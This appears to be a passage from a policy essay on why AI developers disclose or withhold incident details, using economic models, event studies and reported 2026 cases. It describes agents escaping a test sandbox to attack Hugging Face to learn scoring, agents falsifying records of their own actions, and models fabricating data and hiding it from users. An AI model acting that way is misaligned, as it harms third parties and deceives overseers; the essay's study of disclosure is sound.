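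The number of transcripts also affected what the investigators found. On their first two visits, they had about 285, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they had a nearly complete set and first learned that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts. If OpenAI had shared only its first selection, other developers might never have learned that agents' records can be unreliable in this way.

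That does not mean OpenAI should have published all 1,300. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and a competitor could learn from a collection that size how the prototype approaches hard problems. The investigators had to use AI agents for most of the analysis, and they warn that the agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators may have missed. A trusted outsider with access to everything probably does more for safety than thousands of readers with thirty excerpts, as long as the outsider is allowed to publish its findings.

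### What outside experts wanted to know

In July, before either report came out, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed twelve questions that the first disclosures had left open in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The AI researcher Stephen Casper had posed the first four. The article is mainly about whether the law required a report, but its list also helps show how much answering outsiders' questions would expose secrets. The table combines overlapping questions, leaving ten.

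| Question | Does the answer touch a commercial secret? | What had emerged by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| What was the sandbox like, and was it secure enough? | No, though some details could help attackers | A detailed account of its weaknesses |
| What prompts and incentives did the agents have? | Yes, where incentives come from training | The instructions in outline, and a few examples of rewards |
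| How did the models differ from public ones? | In part | Customer filters were off. Some context about the prototype's training stayed secret |
| How hard was the incident to stop, and how long did it take? | No | First measures on 20 July, with one more version of the prototype found on 29 July |
| How did OpenAI detect it, and how late? | No | An alert on 19 July, eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
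| Had anything similar happened before? | No | Yes, since at least May |
| How quickly did OpenAI tell those affected? | No | It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection |
| When and how will testing resume? | Yes, because it indicates the pace of research | Case by case, under tighter restrictions |
| Is any of the harm continuing? | No | OpenAI had shut down the prototype and locked it away |
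| What remains uncertain about the models and their security? | In part | Some gaps in the evidence, but no full account of the prototype's abilities |

Six of the ten questions have nothing to do with trade secrets, and OpenAI answered most of those six well. Its answers about training and the prototype were less detailed. On this evidence, a developer could answer most reasonable questions about an incident without helping its competitors, but would leave out much of why its model misbehaved.

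Arnold and Llerena also observe that many of the public questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Anyone who runs similar tests has a reason to ask how the sandbox failed, though some of these people may have been seeking secrets. The public discussion let them ask without a formal agreement between their companies.

### One incident at three levels of detail

A developer can also protect itself by shortening the account. A fairly full version of the Hugging Face incident, without the technical steps of the attack, might read:

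In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test communicated through a shared package service and used its flaws to reach the internet. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most ran on an unreleased model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. Training had rewarded similar workarounds. Many agents had tasks that no model had solved, and the filters used for customers were off. Staff saw a warning on 27 June but let the test continue. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the test environment, restricted network access and begun monitoring agents' reasoning during training and tests.

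After reading this incident report, another developer could remove impossible tasks, check every shared service for a way out of the test environment, give staff clear authority to stop a test, and search its own training records for workarounds that were rewarded. A competitor would also learn that OpenAI has an unreleased model, along with the model's approximate scale and two of the abilities it was trained for.

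An abstracted version would leave out the names, numbers and training:

> Agents taking a security test used flaws in a shared internal service to communicate, reach the internet and attack another company. Many had tasks they could not complete by permitted means. Staff had investigated earlier warnings but had not stopped the test. The developer has isolated its test systems and set rules for when staff must pause a test.

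This keeps nearly everything a security team needs and gives a competitor almost nothing. The team that trains the model loses a good deal, because it no longer has a reason to check its rewards. Readers also cannot judge whether their own models are capable enough to do the same thing, which may determine how urgently they act.

The one-line version might be:

> AI agents escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems.

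A reader learns that this can happen and might check a sandbox more carefully, but would not know what to check for. Wei and Heim point out that public databases of AI incidents also often lack the information other organisations need to learn from an incident.

Shortening an account can remove details that other developers need and keep commercial ones that they don't. In two sentences of its blog post about the technical report, OpenAI compares the research model's scale with that of GPT-5.6 Sol and lists what the agents did, but does not mention the impossible tasks. To learn from the incident, another company needs to know about the impossible tasks, which are harmless to disclose, but not the scale comparison, which is a commercial detail. A better method is to decide first what another developer would have to change, and then keep whatever explains why.

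### How long the secrets last

The information developers withhold may soon lose its commercial value. Models reach the public within months, and competitors can then test them as much as they like. Employees also take their experience with them when they change companies. If a rival will know the secret by next year, protecting it seems a weak reason to withhold a safety lesson.

Some evidence suggests that methods spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results on many tests and published an account of its training, so OpenAI's lead lasted about four months. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that anything leaked, since DeepSeek may have found its method independently. Either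 way, a secret loses most of its value once a competitor can do the same thing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the use of AI to develop AI has begun to shorten the time between generations of models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. If he is right, facts about any particular model will go out of date sooner. But a lead of a few months is worth more when each generation lasts less than a year, so developers could still become more secretive.

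The argument applies poorly to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, and afterwards it encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it, so competitors will not be able to buy access and probe it. They can examine GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents, and customers cannot normally run it with the hacking filters off. Former employees might describe the unreleased model's training in general terms, but they are unlikely to remember exact figures and their contracts may forbid them to talk.

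Some details also lose their commercial value faster than others. A new model's existence stops being secret when it launches. An agent's computing budget is probably of little use to a competitor after a generation or two of models. A reward design method can stay useful for several generations, and knowing that a method failed is valuable for as long as competitors might otherwise try it. The training details that matter most to safety are therefore likely to be among the last to lose their commercial value.

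Delaying the release of details that soon lose their value to competitors makes more sense than permanently redacting them. OpenAI published its full report 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and it could set a date for restoring the budgets and other figures it removed from the investigators' report. The basic lessons about shared services and impossible tasks should come out sooner. Anthropic had reported similar incidents, according to The Decoder, and any developer running such tests that summer needed those lessons within days.

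## When it pays a company to share a failure with its rivals

A developer may not want to share a safety lesson with its competitors even when it can do so without revealing secrets, because a competitor that avoids an accident keeps customers it might otherwise have lost. But an accident at one AI company can frighten the customers of all the others, or lead governments to restrict the whole industry.

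A simple rule sets these effects against each other. A company that has had a failure gains from telling a rival about it if

d(s − g) + r > c

- d is the fall in the rival's chance of having the same accident, once it has read the report.
- s is what that accident would cost the company that shared, through lost public trust or new rules.
- g is what the company that shared would gain from the rival's trouble, mainly in customers.
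- r is the value of the reports it receives because it shares its own.
- c is the value of the secrets it gives away.

The rule leaves out legal liability and any wish to do the right thing, both of which matter in practice. It also assumes only the rival sees the report. If the public learned of the failure, the company might lose customers.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the report would cut the rival's chance of an accident by five percentage points (d = 0.05). An accident would cost the sharing company $2bn in lost trust and new rules but bring it $0.5bn of the rival's business, for a net loss of $1.5bn. This reduction in risk is worth 0.05 × $1.5bn, or $75m, to the company. If it also receives reports worth $40m in return, it gains $115m for secrets worth $100m, so it shares.

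If the company would instead win $1.5bn of business from the rival's accident, with everything else the same, preventing the accident is worth only $25m. The total falls to $65m, and the company keeps the report to itself. It stops sharing once g passes $0.8bn. If g were larger than s, the company would gain overall from the accident, and would not share even a harmless report without getting something in return.

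Sharing is much easier for airlines. A competitor's crash can scare away their own passengers, so it can hurt them more than it helps them, and their safety data reveals hardly any secrets. AI developers probably gain more from a rival's failure, because a business that loses faith in one company's model can often switch to another's fairly quickly. Having several competitors slightly strengthens the case for sharing, since each would gain only some of the departing customers, while a new law would affect every company.

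A company can also share part of a report. Suppose that a flaw in a shared package service accounts for 0.03 of d and only $5m of c, and that the model's training accounts for the remaining 0.02 and $95m. Describing the flaw is worth $45m and costs $5m, so it pays even if no rival shares anything in return. If g is $1.5bn, the company still gains $10m by describing the flaw. Describing the training is worth $30m and costs $95m. Even if rivals withheld all their own reports until the company described its training, the extra $40m from receiving them would still leave the company with a $25m loss.

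A company that follows the rule will therefore often publish the security lesson but leave out the training. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in mostly fits this pattern.

### Free riding

In the first example, the company must share everything or nothing. Sharing everything gains it $15m overall, but only because it receives reports worth $40m. If it could get those reports without sharing its own, it would save $25m. The rival is in the same position, so the table shows only what the company gains or loses in each case.

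| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | Gains $15m | Loses $25m |
| Company stays silent | Gains $40m | Gains nothing |

The company does better by staying silent, whatever the rival does. If both companies reason like this, neither shares, and each misses out on $15m.

One remedy is to send reports only to companies that contribute, as Kolt and colleagues propose. To do this fairly, the exchange must know whether a silent company had something to report. In this example, it would have to catch and exclude a company that withholds a report at least 62.5% of the time ($25m ÷ $40m) to make sharing worthwhile. It would also have to check what members send, or a company could keep its place by contributing trivial reports. If the exchange can do neither, r falls to zero, because a company receives the same reports whether or not it shares honestly.

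*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) sets out a similar condition for banks that report suspected money laundering to a shared system. A bank that flags more transactions may have to pay for more investigations and reveal information to competitors, so it reports truthfully only if the reward for accuracy outweighs both drawbacks. The system can check accuracy because audits, subpoenas and defaults expose some cases regardless of what the bank reports.

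AI has fewer independent checks. Hugging Face could announce its own break-in, but a near miss inside a developer's test environment may leave no trace that an outsider could find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that neither insurers nor voluntary reporting systems are likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. It recommends some compulsory disclosure, modeled on laws that require companies to announce data breaches. Insurers would benefit from the extra data, but the free-riding problem also supports compulsory disclosure. Enforcing it would still require some way to detect near misses that developers don't report.

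### Does competition help or hurt?

Economists studied this problem in computer security two decades ago, when the American government was encouraging companies to exchange information about intrusions. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of their knowledge to share. Sharing makes the other firm safer at no direct cost to the sharer.

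If someone can enforce sharing at no cost, both firms are better off. But each may also spend less on its own security, so breaches don't necessarily become rarer. In one numerical example, a firm's chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the shared knowledge doesn't fully make up for the firm's cut in spending.

In the model, if sharing is voluntary, the only stable outcome is that neither firm shares. A firm that shares more lets its rival spend less on security, and the rival then has less knowledge to offer in return. This happens even though the firms have no trade secrets to lose and gain nothing from a rival's breach. Gordon and colleagues left out that gain to focus on subtler obstacles, and note that it would give firms another reason not to share. But they also left out any harm one firm's breach does to the other, which is the main reason for a company to warn a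 competitor.

They propose that the exchange charge each firm for the other's losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. In the rule, this raises s until it includes all of the rival's loss, so each firm has a reason to prevent that loss. The exchange would need to verify the losses and know how each firm's spending affected its risk, which nobody could calculate for an AI accident today.

Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an industry exchange. Free riding would explain these figures, but so would embarrassment or fear of lawsuits.

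Gal-Or and Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, two firms choose how much security information to share and how much to invest in security, then set prices for competing products. A firm that shares can lose customers if news of its breaches leaks out. But sharing can also make customers more confident in the rival's product, which lets the rival charge more. The firm that shared then has less pressure to keep its own price down.

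Avoiding a price war matters most when customers see the two products as close substitutes. Gal-Or and Ghose found that stronger competition therefore leads to more sharing, as long as one firm's security spending does not take too many customers from the other. They also found that when one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, both share more and earn more than when they decide at the same time.

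These results hold only if sharing makes customers more willing to buy from the rival. If it makes them less willing, neither firm shares anything. The results also weaken if the shared information lowers the rival's cost on every sale, because the rival can then cut its price. A training method that made a competitor's model cheaper to run would have this effect, while a warning about a package service probably would not. Competition might therefore encourage AI developers to share lessons about security but discourage them from sharing lessons about training.

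The two models differ mainly in that Gordon and colleagues look only at the costs of security, while Gal-Or and Ghose also include the sales that sharing might win. It is an open question whether AI customers would buy more from one developer because another had shared its failures. Businesses hesitant to use AI agents at all might, but a business choosing between two developers might avoid the one with more failures.

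A company that shares information about a failure risks having it leak to rivals. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, the company claimed that CERT had passed its information to third parties, including potential competitors.

### What models of AI races add

Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that developers tell one another about incidents and near misses, and names competitive pressure and fear of antitrust law as obstacles. Formal models of AI races mostly examine how fast and how carefully developers work, so they apply to incident reports only indirectly.

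Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. A team can get ahead by skimping on safety, but if it wins, it is then more likely to cause a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − m ÷ (e × n)

or zero if this is negative. Here m is how much a team's ability matters compared with taking risks, and n is the number of teams. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

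With m = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. These numbers come from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that developers who resent one another's success will take more risks.

In the model, sharing can also be dangerous. If two teams with full enmity know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. An incident report that shows how capable an AI system is could therefore speed up the race, even if its safety lesson helps prevent one kind of accident. Armstrong and colleagues did not include such lessons between teams in their model. They do suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and reduce enmity, and Felstead relies on their work when he argues for collaboration.

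More recent work is more favourable to openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change their speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. They race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and might do either in between. If each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they cannot monitor one another well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

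In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to learn whom they have to beat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so they can also use information to catch a rival that breaks a promise. Real developers compete for years, which makes the newer model more realistic in this respect. But it concerns openness about capabilities, which a developer may consider a more valuable secret than the cause of an accident.

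Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every developer immediately published all its findings about capabilities. No company could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative case with three companies, the most dangerous period of AI development would last 69 months instead of 18. Gan assumed the 18 months and adjusted the strength of the competition to match it. Gan also acknowledges that real publications come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Sharing incident reports is a much smaller step and would leave most of the competition in place.

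Gan's model also illustrates a limit of the decision rule, because each company counts only its own part of the danger that its speed creates. Similarly, s includes the harm a rival's accident would do to the company that shared, but not the harm to everyone else. Much of g and c is business that one company gains and another loses, which matters far more to those companies than to the public. Even companies that follow the rule perfectly will therefore probably share less than the public would want. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, too, firms acting separately shared less than would have maximised their joint profits, and the shortfall was larger when customers' interests were included.

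### What would change the decision

Four common proposals would change different terms in the rule:

- Redaction lowers c, but it also lowers d if it removes something the rival needs to know.
- A consortium raises r if it collects useful reports, checks them and excludes members that stay silent.
- A public safety rating raises g, because customers can see which company is safer and move to it.
- A legal duty adds the expected penalty for silence to the left-hand side, so a company may report even when its secrets are worth more than d(s − g) + r.

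## What it costs a company when an AI failure becomes public

A company that confidentially tells a rival about a failure gives up some secrets. If the failure becomes public, the company may also lose customers, investors or its permission to operate. Fear of those losses gives companies a reason to stay silent even when a report contains no secrets. Economists have a standard way of estimating part of the damage for publicly traded companies.

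### How an event study works

An event study compares what a company's shares did after some news with what they would probably have done without it. The analyst first works out how closely the shares have followed the market or the industry in the past, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. In the simplest version,

expected return = α + β × market return

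where α is the shares' usual daily drift and β is how strongly they respond to the market. Analysts usually estimate both from about a year of trading before the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose a company worth $500bn admits on a Monday that its AI agent has deleted customers' files. Its α is zero and its β is 1.2.

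| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.0% | −3.8% |
| Tuesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | +0.8% | +1.4% |

The CAR is −2.0%, or about $10bn. Monday evening's headlines would have put the loss at 5%, or $25bn.

Even the smaller figure might be chance. If the shares typically stray from their expected return by 1.5 percentage points a day, they will typically stray by about 2.6 points over three days (1.5 × √3), so a CAR of −2.0% after one incident would be unremarkable. If a researcher averaged 100 unrelated incidents, the typical error would shrink to about 0.26 points, and an average CAR of −2.0% would be strong evidence that such incidents lower share prices.

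The choice of benchmark can also distort the result. When Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its competitor AMD rose. Johannesson and colleagues point out that AMD's rise would have lifted an industry index containing it, making Intel's abnormal loss look larger than it was.

The method needs a share price, which private companies don't have. Investors value a private company when it raises money, and by the next round much else has changed. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was until November 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for two decades, so it supplies the best-known examples.

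### Google's bad days

In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The press noticed the error on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100bn, and fell by about another 4% the next day.

The wrong answer was probably not the only cause of that $100bn loss, although the figure is often quoted as its price. The Nasdaq index also fell by about 1.7% on 8 February. More importantly, Microsoft had launched a rival AI search engine the day before, and a Google event in Paris on the 8th disappointed many observers. Investors were probably reacting to the possibility that Google would lose its hold on web search, which the error made easier to believe. The shares had regained their earlier level by early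 April.

A year later, Google's Gemini model produced historically absurd images, including some that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024. Alphabet's shares rose by about 1% that day, but the Nasdaq rose by about 3%, so the abnormal return was negative. The widely reported fall of about 4.4% came on 26 February, after a weekend of criticism. An analyst could reasonably choose either date as the event, and the estimated effect on the share price would depend on that choice.

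Alphabet's shares recovered by 18 March, when they jumped after a report that Apple was considering using Gemini in iPhones. Apple, a large potential customer, was apparently still interested in Gemini despite the recent embarrassment.

### What studies of many incidents have found

Few studies have systematically measured how AI incidents affect share prices. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. The damage was greater for small companies and for more recent failures. Inaccurate output hurt share prices most, followed in order by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfairness. That order does not match the harm to the people affected, and it suggests that shareholders worry mainly about whether the product works.

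*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger loss, an average CAR of −21.04% after AI incidents. But the sample was only five American firms, so a single collapsing share price could account for most of the average. These firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without AI incidents, so some may already have been in trouble.

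Data breaches and other cyber incidents are a better guide to the likely size of the effect, because economists have studied far more of them. One estimate of the average abnormal return is about −0.9%. In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, a study of 31 European privacy fines, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) put the usual short-term loss from corporate scandals at 1–2%. They call these fines penalties for AI violations, though British Airways, for example, paid its fine over an ordinary data breach. They conclude that some repeat offenders and their shareholders now treat fines as a cost of doing business.

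An AI incident could be worse for a developer than a security breach, because the fault lies in the product rather than in the systems around it. But the direct costs can be trivial. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. The airline had to refund him $482 and pay its legal costs.

Shareholders may also have priced in some of the risk before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, sorted American companies outside the technology industry by ESG score, a rating of how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks, and compared their returns in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies in the bottom fifth had a CAR of −2.9%, against about +1.0% for the top fifth, and the gap was larger among companies more exposed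 to AI. Data privacy and security mattered most. If investors already expect a careless company to have accidents, its shares will fall less when one happens, and an event study will understate the cost of carelessness.

Better evidence may come soon. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded between 2016 and September 2026 and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors. It left the effect on share prices to later research. Most companies in such a sample will be businesses that use AI, and only a handful will be frontier developers.

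### The Cruise case

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car struck her and stopped. Then, unable to detect that she was underneath, it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour, according to Mission Local (2023). She survived with serious injuries.

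Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, the next morning. The DMV later said that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the complete video several times.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found some truth in both accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had intended to play the full video at its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented it. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's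 finding that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The firm also found that Cruise kept sharing the incomplete video as the facts emerged.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10bn.

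Cruise's penalties were small by comparison. Humanoid Liability, a website about robot law, lists a $112,500 settlement with the state's utilities commission, a $1.5m federal civil penalty and a separate $500,000 criminal fine. All three concerned what Cruise had told officials or failed to tell them, not how its car had driven.

The Cruise case supports the claim that a cover-up harms a company more than the accident does, but less clearly than people who cite it often suggest. KQED (2023) reported that the DMV based the suspension on both the missing information and the safety of the cars. The DMV doubted that the cars could respond properly when a pedestrian was involved, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning. When GM closed the business, it blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith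 (2024) noted that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel and that the report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions, so outsiders know little about how the parent company saw the affair.

If Cruise had been candid, officials would probably have trusted it more and lifted its suspension sooner, but it's much less certain that the company would have survived.

Cruise left out the dragging, which was the most embarrassing part of the story but not a trade secret, and other people already knew about it. Hiding a fact that others can reveal is a bad risk. An AI developer whose agent misbehaves in a private test has a much better chance of keeping it quiet, so the Cruise case gives it little reason to disclose the failure.

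### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models at the end of the month. If publicity about AI failures were ruinous, the damage should have been visible in the following months.

Both companies did well in those months. In October OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated since it launched its GPT-6 Astra model, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its annualised revenue had reached $50bn, and it projected $70bn by the end of the year. It was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, up from $852bn in March.

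Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut on record. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but strong demand let it charge $83, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares ended the first day at $97.17. Investors had read about the break-ins, and Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but they still paid more than the company had first asked.

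These figures rule out a collapse but cannot show what the incidents cost. OpenAI's projection implied that its annualised revenue would grow by $20bn in under three months, or more than $1.5bn a week. If customers worth $1bn a year had left over the incidents, growth would have replaced that revenue within a week. OpenAI had also launched a new model and cut some prices, and either could have hidden a loss. The $16.3bn revenue figure in Anthropic's prospectus covers only the first half of the year, before the disclosures.

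Anthropic's valuation is no easier to interpret. In early October, prospective investors thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but they had lowered their estimates to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion shortly before the flotation. The Paypers links the first cut to a company briefing on its finances and the next to a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November. That autumn, Anthropic's models also tried to get into government websites, and one sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. Nobody can separate these influences using a handful of estimates from unnamed investors. There is also no good comparison with a similar developer that kept the same kind of incident secret.

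Regulators responded more visibly. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and could lead to civil penalties. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

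The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws at about the same time. Investigators can check a developer's safety advertising against its incident reports, so disclosure may be riskier for a company that sells itself on safety.

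Even in this case, the disclosures may not have caused the FTC's investigation. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident. The disclosures could still have widened the investigation or changed its direction.

The next incident at Anthropic will be easier to study because the company now has a share price, but the usual year of earlier trading data will not be available until about November 2027.

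### Whether rivals gain or lose

A company deciding whether to warn a competitor needs to know how the competitor's accident would affect its own business. The longest record of such effects comes from airline crashes. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand they would otherwise have expected. They found little or no effect on demand for the airline involved before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Shareholders' losses were statistically significant but very small compared with the total cost of a crash to society.

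Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report Borenstein and Zimmerman's finding that an airline loses an average of $4.5m in share value after an accident, and that an average-sized jet airline temporarily loses demand worth about $40m. The $40m is revenue, and an airline with fewer passengers also saves some costs. A study by Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share-price movements after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading, which would give an airline little reason to invest in safety.

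Because the effect on the airline that crashed was so small, competitors had little to gain. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that airlines that shared many routes with the one that crashed did better on the stock market than those that didn't, which suggests that some passengers switched. Airlines with little overlap tended to lose value, presumably because some people avoided flying altogether, as in the research from Taiwan that Savage reviews.

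Aircraft makers have more at stake than airlines. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3m in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about its aircraft's structure. That is nearly five times the average airline's loss, although the two studies used different crashes and companies of different sizes. Chalk thought regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so customers were probably punishing the maker too. Like an aircraft maker, an AI developer designs the product that fails, so its losses, and its rivals' chance to profit from them, may be closer to those in aircraft manufacturing than to those among airlines.

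Whether a rival gains depends largely on whether people blame the company or the technology. AMD's shares rose after Intel's delays because the problem was Intel's own. When American regulators approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly also rose because it was developing a similar drug. Bad news about a technology could likewise hurt competitors. In the study of five financial firms, the rest of the industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

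Both patterns appear in the driverless car industry. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, kept its permits and expanded while Cruise's cars were off the road. But Waymo had a different system and a better relationship with regulators, so officials could treat the failure as specific to Cruise.

The incidents in the summer of 2026 looked more like a problem with the technology than with one company. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported agents that escaped from tests, so a customer alarmed by one company had little reason to feel safer with the other. The FTC sent subpoenas to both. Some investors in Anthropic's IPO worried about a crackdown by the next Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Any new laws would also apply to companies that had never had an incident.

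How a developer describes an incident can affect who gets blamed. If it says its agents escaped through a flaw in widely used software, customers will tend to see a problem that any developer could have. Customers may take their business elsewhere if it says its own training rewarded agents for breaking rules. So a developer has reason to say more about the software than about the training, to protect its reputation as well as its commercial secrets.

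## What developers choose to publish about their own failures

Selective disclosure means publishing some incidents or details and withholding others. Before an incident is published, somebody has to notice and investigate it, and the company has to decide whether to publish, what to include and when. The process can stop at any of these steps, and commercial secrecy explains only some of the incidents that go unpublished.

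### From event to publication

In April 2026, an Anthropic model broke into another organisation's systems during a security test, and nobody at the company noticed until July. Anthropic began searching its old test records only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Without such a search, a company can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents even if some have occurred.

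*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, describes how the company handles cases where someone has noticed a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. According to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether to publish it. The people who decide therefore all work for the company whose reputation is at stake. Cases that did no harm can also qualify, including near misses.

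OpenAI wrote the framework after outsiders discovered an incident it had decided not to publish. That spring, its agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Both reasons concern what OpenAI counted as an incident worth reporting, not trade secrets.

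OpenAI published six other cases with the framework. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. In another, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The public heard about that case eleven months later. OpenAI warned that the six were not a complete account and did not reflect the full range or severity of its cases. Readers therefore can't tell what share of the cases OpenAI has found were published.

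Developers leave out details even when they publish a case. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript from the break-ins by its models and withheld the rest to protect the victims. This is a good reason, since the models had extracted passwords and found ways into real systems. But transcripts can also reveal commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced the decision.

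### Five accounts compared

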